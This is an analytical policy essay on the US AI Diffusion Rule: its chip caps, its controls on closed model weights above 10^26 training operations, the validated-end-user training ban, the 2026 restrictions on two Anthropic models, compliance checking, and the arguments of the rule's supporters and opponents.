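A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in BIS's control on models, gives a measure of these limits. An H100 at 40 percent of full speed performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 50,000 of them would need:

10^26 ÷ (50,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 5,000,000 seconds, or about 58 days

The same calculation for the other limits, and for a run ten times as large, gives these results.

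| H100-equivalents | Limit | 10^26 operations | 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 | One buyer's small orders in one year | 4.7 years | 47 years |
| 50,000 | One country's allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 58 days | 1.6 years |
| 320,000 | One national VEU in one country, 2027 | 9 days | 90 days |

These are the shortest plausible times for chips of this kind at this speed. They assume that all the chips are in one cluster and work on nothing else. A developer also needs computing power for experiments, failed runs and customers who use its finished models. But training with 8-bit numbers can be faster.

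The small-order limit was a serious obstacle. A buyer with 1,700 chips would finish a 10^26-operation run long after other developers had moved on to better models. Ordering another 1,700 each January would shorten the run, but it would still take about two and a half years. A buyer could get a useful result only by illegally combining the orders of many supposedly separate companies.

The country allocation was a much weaker obstacle. A single cluster of 50,000 chips could complete a 10^26-operation run in two months, though nobody would have enough chips for a frontier model if they were divided among universities, hospitals, banks and cloud companies. CSIS predicted that governments would take control of their allocations to put national priorities first. A government that prioritized a domestic AI developer could have given it all 50,000 chips, or 100,000 if the government had an agreement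 with Washington.

Even the first cap on a national VEU, 40,000 chips, would have allowed a training run of 10^26 operations in 72 days. The caps alone therefore could not have kept training above that threshold inside Tier 1. For that, BIS relied on the terms of VEU status, which banned such training elsewhere without its permission. More narrowly, the caps would have kept any one approved company from building a cluster in a single Tier 2 country as large as the biggest ones in the United States, where there was no limit.

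### One generation behind

Morrison Foerster reports that BIS set the national caps one generation, or roughly a year, behind the needs it expected for the most advanced models. If each cap matched the need of a year earlier, BIS expected these models to require about 120,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025 and 320,000 in early 2026.

CSIS explains the gap differently. It treats 10^26 operations as the frontier and 10^25, the level of models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, as the previous generation. The caps do not fit this account, since a company with 40,000 H100s could pass 10^26 in less than three months. Perkins Coie also put the threshold at about twice the compute used to train the most advanced models in January 2025, rather than ten times.

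Keeping foreign developers a generation behind makes more sense as a way to slow them than as a limit on what they could ever achieve. In 2026, an approved company could have had the kind of cluster that leading American developers had in 2025. If the previous year's best model was already dangerous in the wrong hands, the caps would only have delayed the danger. They would have been more useful if the main concern was who had the strongest model at a given time, or if a year was long enough for governments and companies to prepare defences.

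Keeping the gap at one year also required BIS to predict how fast the frontier would move. Its caps tripled between early 2025 and early 2026, then grew by a factor of about 2.7 over the following year. Ansari estimates that training compute doubles every six months, which means it quadruples each year. If the leading clusters had grown that fast from 120,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025, the national cap would have been about 1.3 years behind at the start of 2027. The cap then stayed at 320,000 for the rest of the year, so it would have been 2.3 years behind by the end. The real gap would probably have grown more slowly, since developers also increase training compute by running the same chips for longer.

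BIS declined to set allocations for later years because national security needs, international politics and the AI industry were all changing. Its officials would have had to raise the caps repeatedly to keep foreign companies one generation behind rather than two or three.

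## How did the rule control the weights of closed models?

Limits on chips would have achieved little if a company could train a model in Virginia and then sell its weights to a buyer who could not get enough chips to train one. The rule therefore added an entry to the Commerce Control List, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. BIS worried mainly about what someone could do with a private copy. Developers build in safeguards so that a chatbot refuses to help with a chemical weapon, for example, and anyone who holds the weights can remove those safeguards more easily. A developer also cannot recall a copied file the way it can close a customer's account. BIS thought that a terrorist group that obtained the weights even once might be able to use all of the model's capabilities permanently.

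### Which models 4E091 covered

The category covered the weights of any closed model trained with 10^26 or more operations. Fine-tuning and other later training counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not. BIS explained the count with a very simple model, a single layer with N weights. Running one piece of training data through it takes a multiplication and an addition for each weight, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes another 4N. For D pieces of data, the total is:

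operations = 6 × N × D

A model with one trillion weights therefore reaches 10^26 operations after training on about 16.7 trillion pieces of data, which for a language model are mostly words and fragments of words.

BIS chose this level because models trained with less compute were already stored all over the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would have had no effect. Government experts expected the next generation of models, trained with more than 10^26 operations, to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

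Published weights were exempt, however large the model. Export law treats information as published when the public can get it and pass it on freely. According to AGORA's copy of the regulation, the conditions for approved data centers also didn't prevent anyone from deliberately publishing weights. An American developer would therefore have needed a licence to sell a controlled model's weights to a bank in Brazil, and BIS was inclined to refuse it, but the developer could have posted the same weights online for anyone to download, including in China, without one.

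BIS justified the exemption for open-weight models by citing conditions in January 2025. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones, partly because closed developers kept their better methods secret. Open weights also let small research groups study safety and small companies build products such as translation tools. BIS concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks for now. Its only plan if open models caught up was to monitor them and consider what to do.

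Anyone who fine-tuned an open model could keep the result private and still be exempt if the fine-tuning used no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations. The limit would be higher if the threshold for closed models had risen. The preamble gives the figure as 2 × 10^25, which looks like a mistake, because the rule also used a limit of 25 percent, and 25 percent of 10^26 is 2.5 × 10^25.

### How an open release raised the threshold

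BIS saw no reason to guard a closed model if anyone could download something better. It therefore exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model, using the most efficient published methods. "Match" meant scoring as well on a combination of widely used benchmarks. In practice the threshold was:

threshold = 10^26, or the operations needed to match the best open model, whichever is larger

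Suppose company A has a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and company B has one trained with 4 × 10^26. Both companies' weights are controlled as long as matching the best open model would take less than 10^26 operations. If a third developer then publishes an open model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match, the threshold rises to that level for everyone. Company A no longer needs a licence under 4E091 for any country, but company B still does. If someone later publishes an open model that would take 5 × 10^26 operations to match, company B no longer needs a licence either.

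A strong model published by a Chinese company would have loosened the American control as much as one published by Meta, without any decision by BIS.

The test was based on how much computing a closed model had used, not how good the model was. With good secret methods, which BIS itself had said closed developers had, company A might use its 2 × 10^26 operations to train a much better model than the best open one and still be free to export the weights. Company B might have used its computing badly and produced a worse model, which would remain under control.

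BIS also wrote that the threshold "should not decrease" because of better published training methods, even though these methods reduce the number of operations needed to match a given open model. This gave exporters some certainty, since a model that was exempt one year would not become controlled the next. It also meant that developers could train increasingly capable models without exceeding the threshold.

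A developer knows how many operations it used to train its own model but can only estimate how many are needed to match someone else's. BIS let companies make this judgement themselves, relying on BIS guidance or on technical opinions from the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested AI models. They could also ask BIS for a ruling.

### Who could receive controlled weights

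Like the chip controls, the controls on weights required a licence for every country and then exempted most dealings among the allies. For everyone else, they were much stricter than the chip controls. A company based in Tier 2 could buy 1,700 H100s a year without a licence and apply for a share of its country's allocation, but the rule had no small-order exemption or country allocation for weights. BIS would start from a presumption of denial if the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters outside Tier 1.

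A company based in Tier 1 could receive controlled weights without a licence in any Tier 1 country. It could also keep copies in Tier 2 if the data center met certain security requirements. Microsoft, for example, could have run a controlled model from OpenAI in its own data center in Brazil. But OpenAI would have needed a licence to give the weights to a Brazilian cloud company, even if BIS had approved that company as a national VEU with tens of thousands of chips. It would also have needed a licence to give them to the London branch of an Indian company.

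US export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. Applied to model weights, this would have required American developers to seek licences for many of their own researchers. BIS therefore exempted permanent regular employees of companies based in Tier 1, whatever their nationality. A Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of an American developer could work with controlled weights without a licence, but a visiting Chinese researcher might have needed one.

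Weights could also leave the United States through a rented data center. If the American subsidiary of an Indian company trained a controlled model on rented chips in Texas, receiving the weights there would not be an export, but sending them to its parent in India would need a licence. BIS warned cloud providers that this was a substantial risk and that they might share the blame for a violation. It told them to ask such customers whether they planned to export the model.

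### Models trained in other countries

BIS wanted the same limits to apply to a controlled model that was trained in Paris or Abu Dhabi and had never been in the United States. So it wrote a new foreign direct product rule, similar to the one that brings Taiwanese-made chips under US law.

BIS in effect treated a data center as a factory, the AI chips in it as the factory's major components, and the weights as its product. If the chips fell under US export law, so did any controlled model produced there. A controlled model trained in France on Nvidia chips would have fallen under US export law.

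Not every foreign developer would have needed a licence. A French company could have kept its model in France or passed the weights to a Japanese partner under the same exception that American companies used. But to license the weights to a company in Switzerland or Morocco, it would have had to apply to BIS, which would have started from a presumption of denial. Further training on chips that US law did not cover would not have exempted the model, so a developer could avoid the controls only by training without controlled chips from the start.

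Gibson Dunn said the new rule had "breathtaking scope", because so few advanced chips are made without American technology that the rule would have covered nearly every closed model above the threshold. The firm also doubted that BIS could enforce it. Foreign developers might not know that the US claimed jurisdiction, or might not accept the claim, and BIS was already writing such rules faster than it could enforce them abroad.

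Unlike a shipment of chips, a weights file can cross a border in a few hours over an ordinary internet connection, without passing through customs. BIS would have had to rely on companies reporting honestly and on the threat of cutting off future chips. That threat would have had much less force against a developer that already had all the chips it wanted than against one that needed a new cluster every year.

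### Security terms for storing weights

Copies of controlled weights in Tier 2 countries had to be kept in a data center that met three sets of requirements, which also applied to validated end users (VEUs).

The first set was based on FedRAMP High, the strictest US government baseline for cloud services handling unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm compliance every year. The data center needed windowless core server areas and either 24-hour guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. The owner also needed procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips, which addressed the fear that a host government might take over an American company's equipment.

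The second set dealt with the weights themselves. The company had to store them on dedicated devices that no other organisation used. It had to review every interface that gave access to the weights, even indirectly, work out the data rate each one needed to do its job, and limit it to that rate. If someone could extract the weights in six months or less at the permitted rate, the company could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined interface, such as one for answering questions or fine-tuning.

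A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a file of one terabyte. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so the six-month limit works out as:

10^12 bytes ÷ 15,800,000 seconds = about 63,000 bytes per second

An ordinary home internet connection can carry many times that limit. Most interfaces for a busy commercial model would therefore have exceeded it and needed the stricter, narrow design. Only an interface kept below the limit would have forced a thief to spend more than six months copying the weights, so a company with a faster one had to rely on the narrow design to keep the weights from getting out.

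The third set covered staff. Companies had to vet anyone who could enter the data center without an escort. They had to exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country or Macau, and look more closely at those who had worked for companies based there. They also needed a programme to detect insider threats.

These security terms protected copies of the weights abroad better than the original in the United States. Storing weights in the United States is not an export, so a developer that kept them only there did not have to meet the terms unless it wanted VEU status. A spy could target the American copy instead. The rule was also unclear about whether the terms covered copies in allied countries. BIS's preamble suggests that they applied to the whole exception, but the regulation ties them most directly to copies outside Tier 1.

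The rule placed no new limits on using a model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send questions to the model and receive answers. A Brazilian bank that could not have the weights could still pay to use the model. VEUs could also rent out their chips for inference, and BIS said it would forbid this only if it put equivalent restrictions on computing in the United States. BIS wanted to control the location of the weights and the largest clusters while letting people almost everywhere benefit from the models. Not having the weights made little difference to a bank that only wanted answers, but it would have mattered much more to a government that did not want to depend on an American company's servers.

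### Was 10^26 operations a good test?

A count of training operations has practical advantages. Developers set a computing budget before they begin, so they can tell in advance whether a model will be controlled. BIS could roughly check the count against the size of the cluster and the length of the run. BIS also cited research showing that performance tends to rise with training compute. It said this held only if the model's architecture, meaning the design of its operations, stayed the same, but architectures and training methods kept changing.

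DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, showed how much this mattered five days after BIS published the rule. It released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best public model on mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek had built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which uses only 37 billion of its weights for each fragment of text, and which it had trained on 14.8 trillion fragments. BIS's formula gives:

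6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = about 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 percent of the rule's threshold of 10^26 operations, and the later training that turned V3 into R1 added comparatively little. R1 was exempt anyway because DeepSeek had published its weights, but a closed model trained in the same way would also have fallen far below the threshold.

R1 is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out long chains of steps before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the first well-known model of this kind, o1, in September 2024. These models often do better on hard problems when they have more time to work on them. BIS counted the operations used to teach a model to reason this way, but not those the model used while reasoning, so two models with the same count could differ greatly in what they could do. This weakened the case for judging weights by their training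 alone. It also strengthened the case for controlling chips, because someone who stole a reasoning model would still need a lot of computing power to get the most out of it.

Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another, can also give a small model abilities that took far more computing to produce the first time. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1, to improve several much smaller open models. BIS had foreseen this. If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data and, if the other model was closed, the operations spent training it. A small model trained with 10^24 operations, mostly on unpublished answers from a closed model that had taken 2 × 10^26 to train, would therefore have counted as more than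 2 × 10^26.

The provision was sensible but easy to get around. A developer could publish the answers before training on them, or keep them just below 10 percent of the total. A company that had collected answers through an API would often not know how much computing power had been used to train the original model, since many developers keep this secret. It would also have been reluctant to tell BIS how it had obtained its data.

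The test could also cover models that no longer mattered much. If training a frontier model took about 5 × 10^25 operations in January 2025, as Perkins Coie estimated, and that figure doubled every six months, it would have reached 2 × 10^26 by January 2026 and 8 × 10^26 by January 2027. A model trained with 10^26 operations would then have been about 18 months behind the frontier, yet an application for a licence to send its weights to an Indian company would still have faced a presumption of denial. Without a new rule, only the release of a sufficiently strong open model could have lifted the control.

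The count was therefore a reasonable way to choose which models to examine more closely in early 2025, but a poor basis for deciding which ones to keep from foreign companies. Testing what each model can do would have been more accurate, but a developer gets those results only after paying for the training, and they depend on how hard the testers try. BIS could have used the count to select models for testing and then based its licensing decisions on the results. It said it would consider better measures as they appeared, but the Commerce Department abandoned the rule before companies had to apply for any licences under it.

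### The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic

Although the Commerce Department refused to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, in June 2026 it imposed a stricter control on two models from Anthropic, the American developer of Claude. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter ordering it not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). This meant Anthropic would need a licence before any foreign person could use them. It took both models offline on 12 June.

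The letter restricted much more than 4E091 did. BIS had deliberately left people free to use controlled models through apps and APIs, but the letter stopped this. It also made no distinction between allies and adversaries, so it applied equally to users in London and Shanghai, and to British citizens living in New York. Companies that sell access over the internet rarely know their customers' nationality, which is probably why Anthropic withdrew the models altogether.

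BIS had long been able to tell an individual company by letter that it needed a licence. In August 2022 it used this power to stop Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China, weeks before it published the first general chip controls. Applying an export control to the everyday use of a commercial AI model was new. Three days after the models went offline, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026) discussed the restrictions as unprecedented. Egan had previously been a legal adviser at the National Security Council and the State Department.

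The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing its national security concerns, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic announced that it would begin restoring access the next day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. It is less clear what those concerns were. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reports that the restrictions began after the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that the company still had not learned the reason for them when they ended. The dispute with the Pentagon may have played a part, but the order of events does not prove it.

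A letter has advantages over a published category. Officials can act within days and name the model that worries them, without first finding a number that separates dangerous models from harmless ones. If Commerce had learned in June 2026 that Mythos could do something unusually dangerous, 4E091, even if enforced, would not have stopped foreign customers from using the model through the API. A letter is also easier to withdraw. Commerce lifted the restrictions on Anthropic 18 days after the models went offline, whereas 4E091 stayed in the regulations until November 2026, long after the department announced that it would not enforce the rule.

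But nobody outside the government could have predicted the letter. Under 4E091, a developer could read the definition, estimate whether its next model would be covered, and look for an exception. Its competitors faced the same test, and companies had four months to prepare and comment. Anthropic had no such notice, and OpenAI and Google could not tell from the letter what would lead to the same treatment for them. Foreign customers learned that they could suddenly lose access to an American model they relied on, even in an allied country. That gave them a reason to prefer open-weight models, which they can keep on their own machines regardless of 4E091 or a letter to an American company.

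## Could anyone outside the listed allies still have trained a frontier model?

Several kinds of developer outside the listed allies could have trained a frontier model, at least for a while. The chip limits were too loose to keep large training runs inside Tier 1, so BIS also wrote a ban on training into the conditions that validated end users (VEUs) had to accept. The ban is in paragraph 7 of the VEU guidelines (Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the export regulations). It did not apply to companies that got their chips in other ways, and some of its wording was unclear.

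### What paragraph 7 banned

Under paragraph 7, a VEU needed permission from BIS to train a controlled model anywhere outside Tier 1. It also needed permission to rent out computing power for such training to a company headquartered outside Tier 1, wherever the chips were. An approved American cloud company would therefore have needed permission to let an Indian developer train a controlled model, whether in Texas or Mumbai. BIS did not publish criteria for granting permission.

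The ban covered the VEU's parent companies and subsidiaries. It applied to all of the group's training, so a company could not avoid it by using chips it had bought before becoming a VEU. It also covered training "in whole or in part", so a developer that split one run between Ohio and Malaysia would have broken the terms even if the Malaysian data center did only 5% of the work.

A VEU could, however, fine-tune a controlled model outside Tier 1 if doing so used no more than 25 percent of the operations in the original training. An American company that trained a model in Texas with 2 × 10^26 operations could have used up to 5 × 10^25 more to fine-tune it in Malaysia, which would take 70,000 H100s about three weeks at 40 percent of full speed. The allowance was generous because developers were beginning to spend much more on later training, such as teaching a model to reason. The guidelines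 do not define fine-tuning or explain whether several rounds count together.

A VEU could also train any model below the threshold of 10^26 operations, which Perkins Coie estimated was about twice what the most advanced models had used by January 2025. A VEU in Abu Dhabi could therefore have trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, more than any existing model had used, and its first cap of 40,000 H100-equivalents would have been enough to do it in about 65 days. Paragraph 7 would not have kept VEUs from training frontier models outside Tier 1 until the frontier passed the threshold, which would have happened around the middle of 2025 if training compute doubled every six months. The ban would also have loosened whenever a strong open model raised the threshold.

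### An American cloud company in Malaysia

An American company with universal VEU status could build data centers in Malaysia up to its 7 percent share. It could run models there for customers, fine-tune them and store controlled weights if the data center met the security terms. It would need permission to train a controlled model there. Gibson Dunn similarly describes VEU approval as conditional on keeping the computing power for frontier training in a handful of countries.

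The company could still have trained its models, but this would have changed where it did so. It could have done the original training in Virginia and then copied the weights to Malaysia.

The company could instead have bought chips for Malaysia under an ordinary licence. Paragraph 7 applied only to VEUs, and BIS did not write a similar ban into its general licensing policy, although it could attach conditions to individual licences. But the company would then have had to compete for Malaysia's allocation of 50,000 H100-equivalents. It would also have had to go without VEU status everywhere else, because paragraph 7 applied to the whole group. A large cloud company would probably have rejected those terms.

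### A Gulf company with national VEU status

A Gulf company with national VEU status could eventually have had 320,000 H100-equivalents at home, but paragraph 7 barred it from using them to train a controlled model there without permission. Under paragraph 8, a VEU could store controlled weights outside Tier 1 only in a facility that a company based in Tier 1 owned or operated. An Emirati company therefore could not store them in a domestic data center that it both owned and ran, though one run by Microsoft could qualify. This made the fine-tuning allowance of little use to a Gulf company working alone, except on models that 4E091 did not control.

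Another option for the company was to train abroad. Paragraph 7 restricted training outside Tier 1 and renting to companies based outside Tier 1, but it did not restrict what a Gulf company did with its own chips inside Tier 1. The company could apparently have built a data center in France, trained a controlled model there, and kept the weights there. It would have needed either national VEU status for France or a licence, which BIS would have reviewed with a presumption of approval. It could then have served customers at home through an API.

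This reading fits the preamble, in which BIS said its strategy focused on "the physical locations of model weights and large clusters". It is still uncertain in practice. According to AGORA's copy of the regulation, BIS could set further requirements for a national VEU depending on the location and its risks. BIS could also have attached a training ban to a licence for chips in France. To move the weights to its home country, the company would have needed a separate licence, with a presumption of denial.

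### An Indian company buying under the country allocation

An Indian company without VEU status could apply for chips from India's allocation. If it received all 50,000 H100-equivalents, it could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about two months. BIS evidently did not intend this, since it wrote that the allocation would let companies develop models "short of the frontier". But it relied on the number of chips to keep them short of it. Paragraph 7 did not apply to the company, so the company could legally have trained a controlled model in India unless BIS added a condition to its licence.

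It is less clear what the company could have done with the finished weights. Because the chips were under US jurisdiction, the new foreign direct product rule would have brought the weights under US export law even if they never left India. But BIS required a licence only to export, reexport or transfer them within a country. A company that trained a model in Mumbai and ran it on the same site would ordinarily do none of these things, so it probably would not have needed a licence. BIS noted in the preamble that jurisdiction over a model did not in itself create a licence requirement.

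Some doubt remains because, in US export law, a transfer within a country can mean a change in how someone uses an item or in who uses it. BIS could have argued that a company changed a research model's use by putting it into commercial service. It did not discuss this in the preamble.

The company would have had much more trouble sharing its model. It would have needed a licence to copy the weights to its own branch in Dubai or to give them to another Indian company, and BIS would have started from a presumption of denial.

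Employing foreign engineers could have been difficult too, because BIS exempted only companies based in Tier 1 from the deemed-export rules for permanent staff. An Indian company might therefore have needed an American licence to let a Nepali engineer in Mumbai work with the company's own model weights.

### A company renting chips in Paris or Texas

A Tier 2 company that could not buy enough chips could try to rent them instead. BIS tried to prevent this in allied countries through the certification attached to the Tier 1 exception, in which the chips' owner promised to get BIS's permission before renting them to companies from outside Tier 1 for training controlled models.

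BIS described this promise in two ways. In the preamble, it ruled out renting access "sufficient to train" a controlled model. In the certification, as AGORA reproduces it, the owner agrees not to rent access "for training" one. The preamble's wording could rule out any sufficiently large rental, even to a customer that only wanted to run a chatbot, while the certification's wording depends on the customer's purpose, which the owner may not know. The certification would probably have prevailed, because that was what the owner signed.

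The certification covered only chips received under the exception. A French owner could still have rented out chips it had bought before the rule, unless it was also a VEU and so had to follow paragraph 7.

In the United States, the outcome depended on whether the cloud company had VEU status. A company that bought its chips domestically would not ordinarily have needed the Tier 1 exception, so it would not have signed the certification. It would instead have had to consider BIS's warning about training controlled models for customers based outside Tier 1 ("red flag 28" in the guidance for exporters).

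In the preamble, BIS explained red flag 28 by describing an American subsidiary of a foreign company that hires an American cloud provider, and Mayer Brown reads the red flag the same way. But its wording is broader and covers any customer based outside Tier 1, not only American subsidiaries.

Neither reading makes the training itself illegal. An Indian company could have rented chips in Texas from a provider without VEU status, trained a controlled model, kept the weights there and served users in India through an API. It would have needed a licence to move the weights to India.

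Such a provider would have been harder to find, because the largest American cloud companies had strong reasons to seek universal VEU status, which would have prevented them from renting out chips for this purpose even in the United States. The customer would have had to find a smaller company that did not need VEU status but could spare about 32,000 H100s for three months.

An Indian group might also have argued that its California subsidiary was an American customer. Paragraph 7 restricts renting to a company "headquartered outside" Tier 1 but does not mention the company's ultimate parent, while red flag 28 and the certification cover both. BIS would probably have rejected the argument, since it was trying to prevent this kind of arrangement, but the wording was open to dispute.

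### A Chinese-owned company

A company based in China, or one with a Chinese parent, faced the strictest limits wherever it operated. It could not use the Tier 1 exception, the small-order exception or the VEU programme, and its licence applications faced a presumption of denial. It would therefore have had almost no legal way to buy enough data-center chips to train a controlled model. It also faced the same limits as Indian and Emirati companies on renting chips for such training.

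Chinese companies would have had more freedom to train smaller models on rented chips. The rule's terms on renting mainly concerned the training of controlled models. They were narrower than Gibson Dunn suggests when it describes the rule as an attempt to close the loophole that let companies in embargoed countries rent AI computing power abroad. A Chinese company could still have rented chips in Malaysia to run a finished model or train one with fewer than 10^26 operations, as long as it did not break separate rules on military and other prohibited uses. DeepSeek had trained its V3 model with about 3 percent of that number of operations.

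In a policy statement, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that it might add foreign companies to the Entity List, which would restrict their access to American technology. The warning covered companies that trained models for firms based in China or another embargoed country, if those models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It applied regardless of the threshold, and even if the foreign company had not violated the export regulations.

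The AI Diffusion Rule did little to stop a Chinese company from training inside China with chips it already had or could buy from Chinese manufacturers. Such a company could train a model of any size and keep the weights in China without asking BIS for permission. Older US controls limited how many advanced American chips the company could legally add.

### A developer that meant to publish its weights

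Once a developer published its weights, 4E091 no longer controlled them. Covington describes the licence requirement as covering "non-public model weights". But weights are not public during training, so the ban on training could still apply to a developer that planned to publish them.

The VEU guidelines end with an exemption for "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute had published the weights of its Falcon models. If it had become a VEU and wanted to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations at home, it might have argued that a ban on training would prevent it from publishing the model. BIS could have replied that the exemption covered the release but not the training.

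BIS would have had the stronger case. Paragraph 7 of the guidelines covers training separately, and the exemption does not mention it. A plan to publish is also hard to enforce, since the developer could change its mind after seeing how capable the model was. A cautious VEU would have asked for permission before starting.

A developer that bought chips under a country allocation did not face this problem, because paragraph 7 did not apply to it. It could have trained a large model in India and published the weights without a 4E091 licence, but it would have needed one to send an unpublished early version abroad for testing. A developer renting in Paris had less protection than either, because the data-center owner's signed certification contained no exemption for publication.

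### How BIS would have checked compliance

Every February and August, VEUs had to report to BIS the number of advanced chips in each facility, including those of parent companies and subsidiaries, and account for chips that they had lost, damaged, moved or resold. They also had to file separate inventory reports every January and July, and national VEUs had to include a list of current customers. Universal VEUs did not have to list theirs, so BIS would not routinely have known who was renting chips from an American cloud company in Malaysia.

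Universal VEUs had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. For national VEUs, BIS suggested checking the chips' location with ping times, which measure how long a signal takes to reach a computer and return. A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. An operator can delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster, so the ping time limits how far away the chip can be. If a server in Abu Dhabi receives a chip's reply within two milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 400 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 200 kilometres.

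A ping time could show where a chip was, but neither ping times nor chip counts could show whether someone was using the chips to train a controlled model. A VEU with 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days, or about six runs between two reports. BIS did not ask VEUs to report each large run.

BIS would have had to find unauthorized training in other ways. VEUs had to keep logs of how customers used their systems, preserve compliance records for five years, tell BIS if they failed to meet any requirement, and let officials review their records and facilities. An auditor might have noticed thousands of chips working on one job for weeks, but would have needed more information to tell how many operations the job took or whether it produced a controlled model.

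The Department of Commerce (2024) had proposed rules for American cloud companies under an executive order that allowed it to require reports on foreign customers training large models. These reports would have given officials some of the missing information, but the order limited them to models with capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber activity. Trump revoked the order a week after BIS released the AI Diffusion Rule.

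BIS could punish a VEU by revoking its status in one country or worldwide and refusing it further chips. An American cloud company would have had a lot to lose, because it needed that status to build large data centers across most of the world. BIS could also revoke a company's status if either government ended the agreement that status depended on, even if the company had complied.

### Did BIS have the means?

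BIS estimated that the rule would bring in about 800 more submissions, which it did not expect to exceed its existing paperwork estimates. Those expectations could have been realistic if most buyers used exceptions and only a few dozen companies sought VEU status. But processing applications is a small part of supervising data centers around the world, and BIS did not estimate how many inspections it would need or how many technical staff could interpret the records.

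BIS's task was easiest with the largest VEUs. Few companies could afford such large clusters, the buildings were hard to hide, and accredited outside assessors had to check security every year. These companies also wanted to keep buying chips. BIS could probably have detected large discrepancies in their chip counts, even if it could not follow every training run.

BIS would have had far less information about rented chips in allied countries. A French data-center owner had to sign the certification only once, and did not have to report regularly on its customers afterwards under the exception. A Tier 2 company with an ordinary licence did not have a VEU's reporting duties either, unless BIS added them to the licence. To catch violations by these companies, BIS would have depended on tips, intelligence, help from allied governments and the caution of the chip owners.

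Gibson Dunn's doubts about enforcement abroad are most convincing for foreign developers that already had chips. If an Indian company copied its own controlled weights to Dubai, BIS might never find out, and the company might not accept that it needed American permission.

### Whom the rule would have stopped

Once the frontier passed 10^26 operations, the rule would have stopped approved companies from training frontier closed models in the Gulf, Southeast Asia or other Tier 2 countries without permission. American cloud companies would have had to train them in the United States or an allied country instead. A local company such as G42 would have had to build abroad and leave its weights there. Tier 2 start-ups that depended on rented chips would have had the fewest options, because most large cloud companies could not have rented them chips to train such models. Chinese-owned companies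 would also have found it harder to rent enough computing power for a controlled model.

Developers based in the 18 allied countries could have continued much as before. The French developer Mistral, for example, could have trained a model of any size in France and sold access to it worldwide. In Tier 2, BIS could have licensed a country's entire allocation to one developer that was not a VEU, which could then have trained a model at home using 10^26 operations. The developer would have struggled to stay at the frontier for long with so few chips.

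## Who supported the rule, who opposed it, and how strong were their arguments?

Most of the argument over the AI Diffusion Rule was about its design, and nearly all the Americans on both sides agreed that China should not get the best chips. Chipmakers, cloud companies and the governments of Tier 2 countries wanted the United States to change or withdraw the rule. The AI developer Anthropic and the leaders of a House committee on China supported it. BIS had issued it as an interim final rule, a type that takes legal effect before the agency invites comments. The public docket held 67 comments in May 2025, the month the comment period ended.

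### Who objected to the aim itself?

Oracle was planning large data centers in Malaysia, so the rule's limits threatened its business. Even so, in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, Oracle executive vice president Ken Glueck (2025) agreed that the United States had to control the use of AI chips abroad to develop weapons of mass destruction or frontier models that might lead to artificial general intelligence. Glueck, who was writing about a leaked draft, wanted BIS to identify the very largest clusters, find out who controlled and used them, and regulate only those. He thought nobody could hide such clusters, because they draw so much power.

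That approach would have spared hospitals and banks a lot of paperwork. It would have done less to stop smuggling, because a smuggler can buy a few hundred chips at a time through small companies and assemble them in China, where American inspectors cannot go.

Microsoft also wanted to keep part of the rule. In February 2025, its president, Brad Smith, argued in Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* for keeping the security standards for data centers and the restrictions on who could use them, but removing the caps on quantity. Microsoft already had data centers in several Tier 2 countries, and the caps were the part of the rule that limited its sales there. Two Republican House members, Rich McCormick and Scott Franklin, took a similar view. In a letter (Office of Representative McCormick, 2025), they endorsed the goal of stopping chips from reaching China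 but objected to the tiers and caps.

Nvidia came closest to rejecting the whole idea. Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs, wrote that the rules "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security". Nvidia had more to lose than any other company. It earned more from chip sales abroad than at home, and 17 percent of its revenue came from China, according to Fortune (2025). Finkle also complained that the rule covered technology found in gaming PCs, but BIS let sellers ship gaming cards freely outside the embargoed countries and Macau. His claim about security is hard to accept too, because the rule would have made BIS review large orders in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, where it had previously reviewed none.

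The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, questioned whether the United States should limit the spread of its AI at all. In its comment to BIS, it argued that American developers needed worldwide usage data for research and could collect it only if people everywhere used their models. This was a weaker objection to the AI Diffusion Rule than to export controls in general, because the rule still let customers in most countries use American models over the internet.

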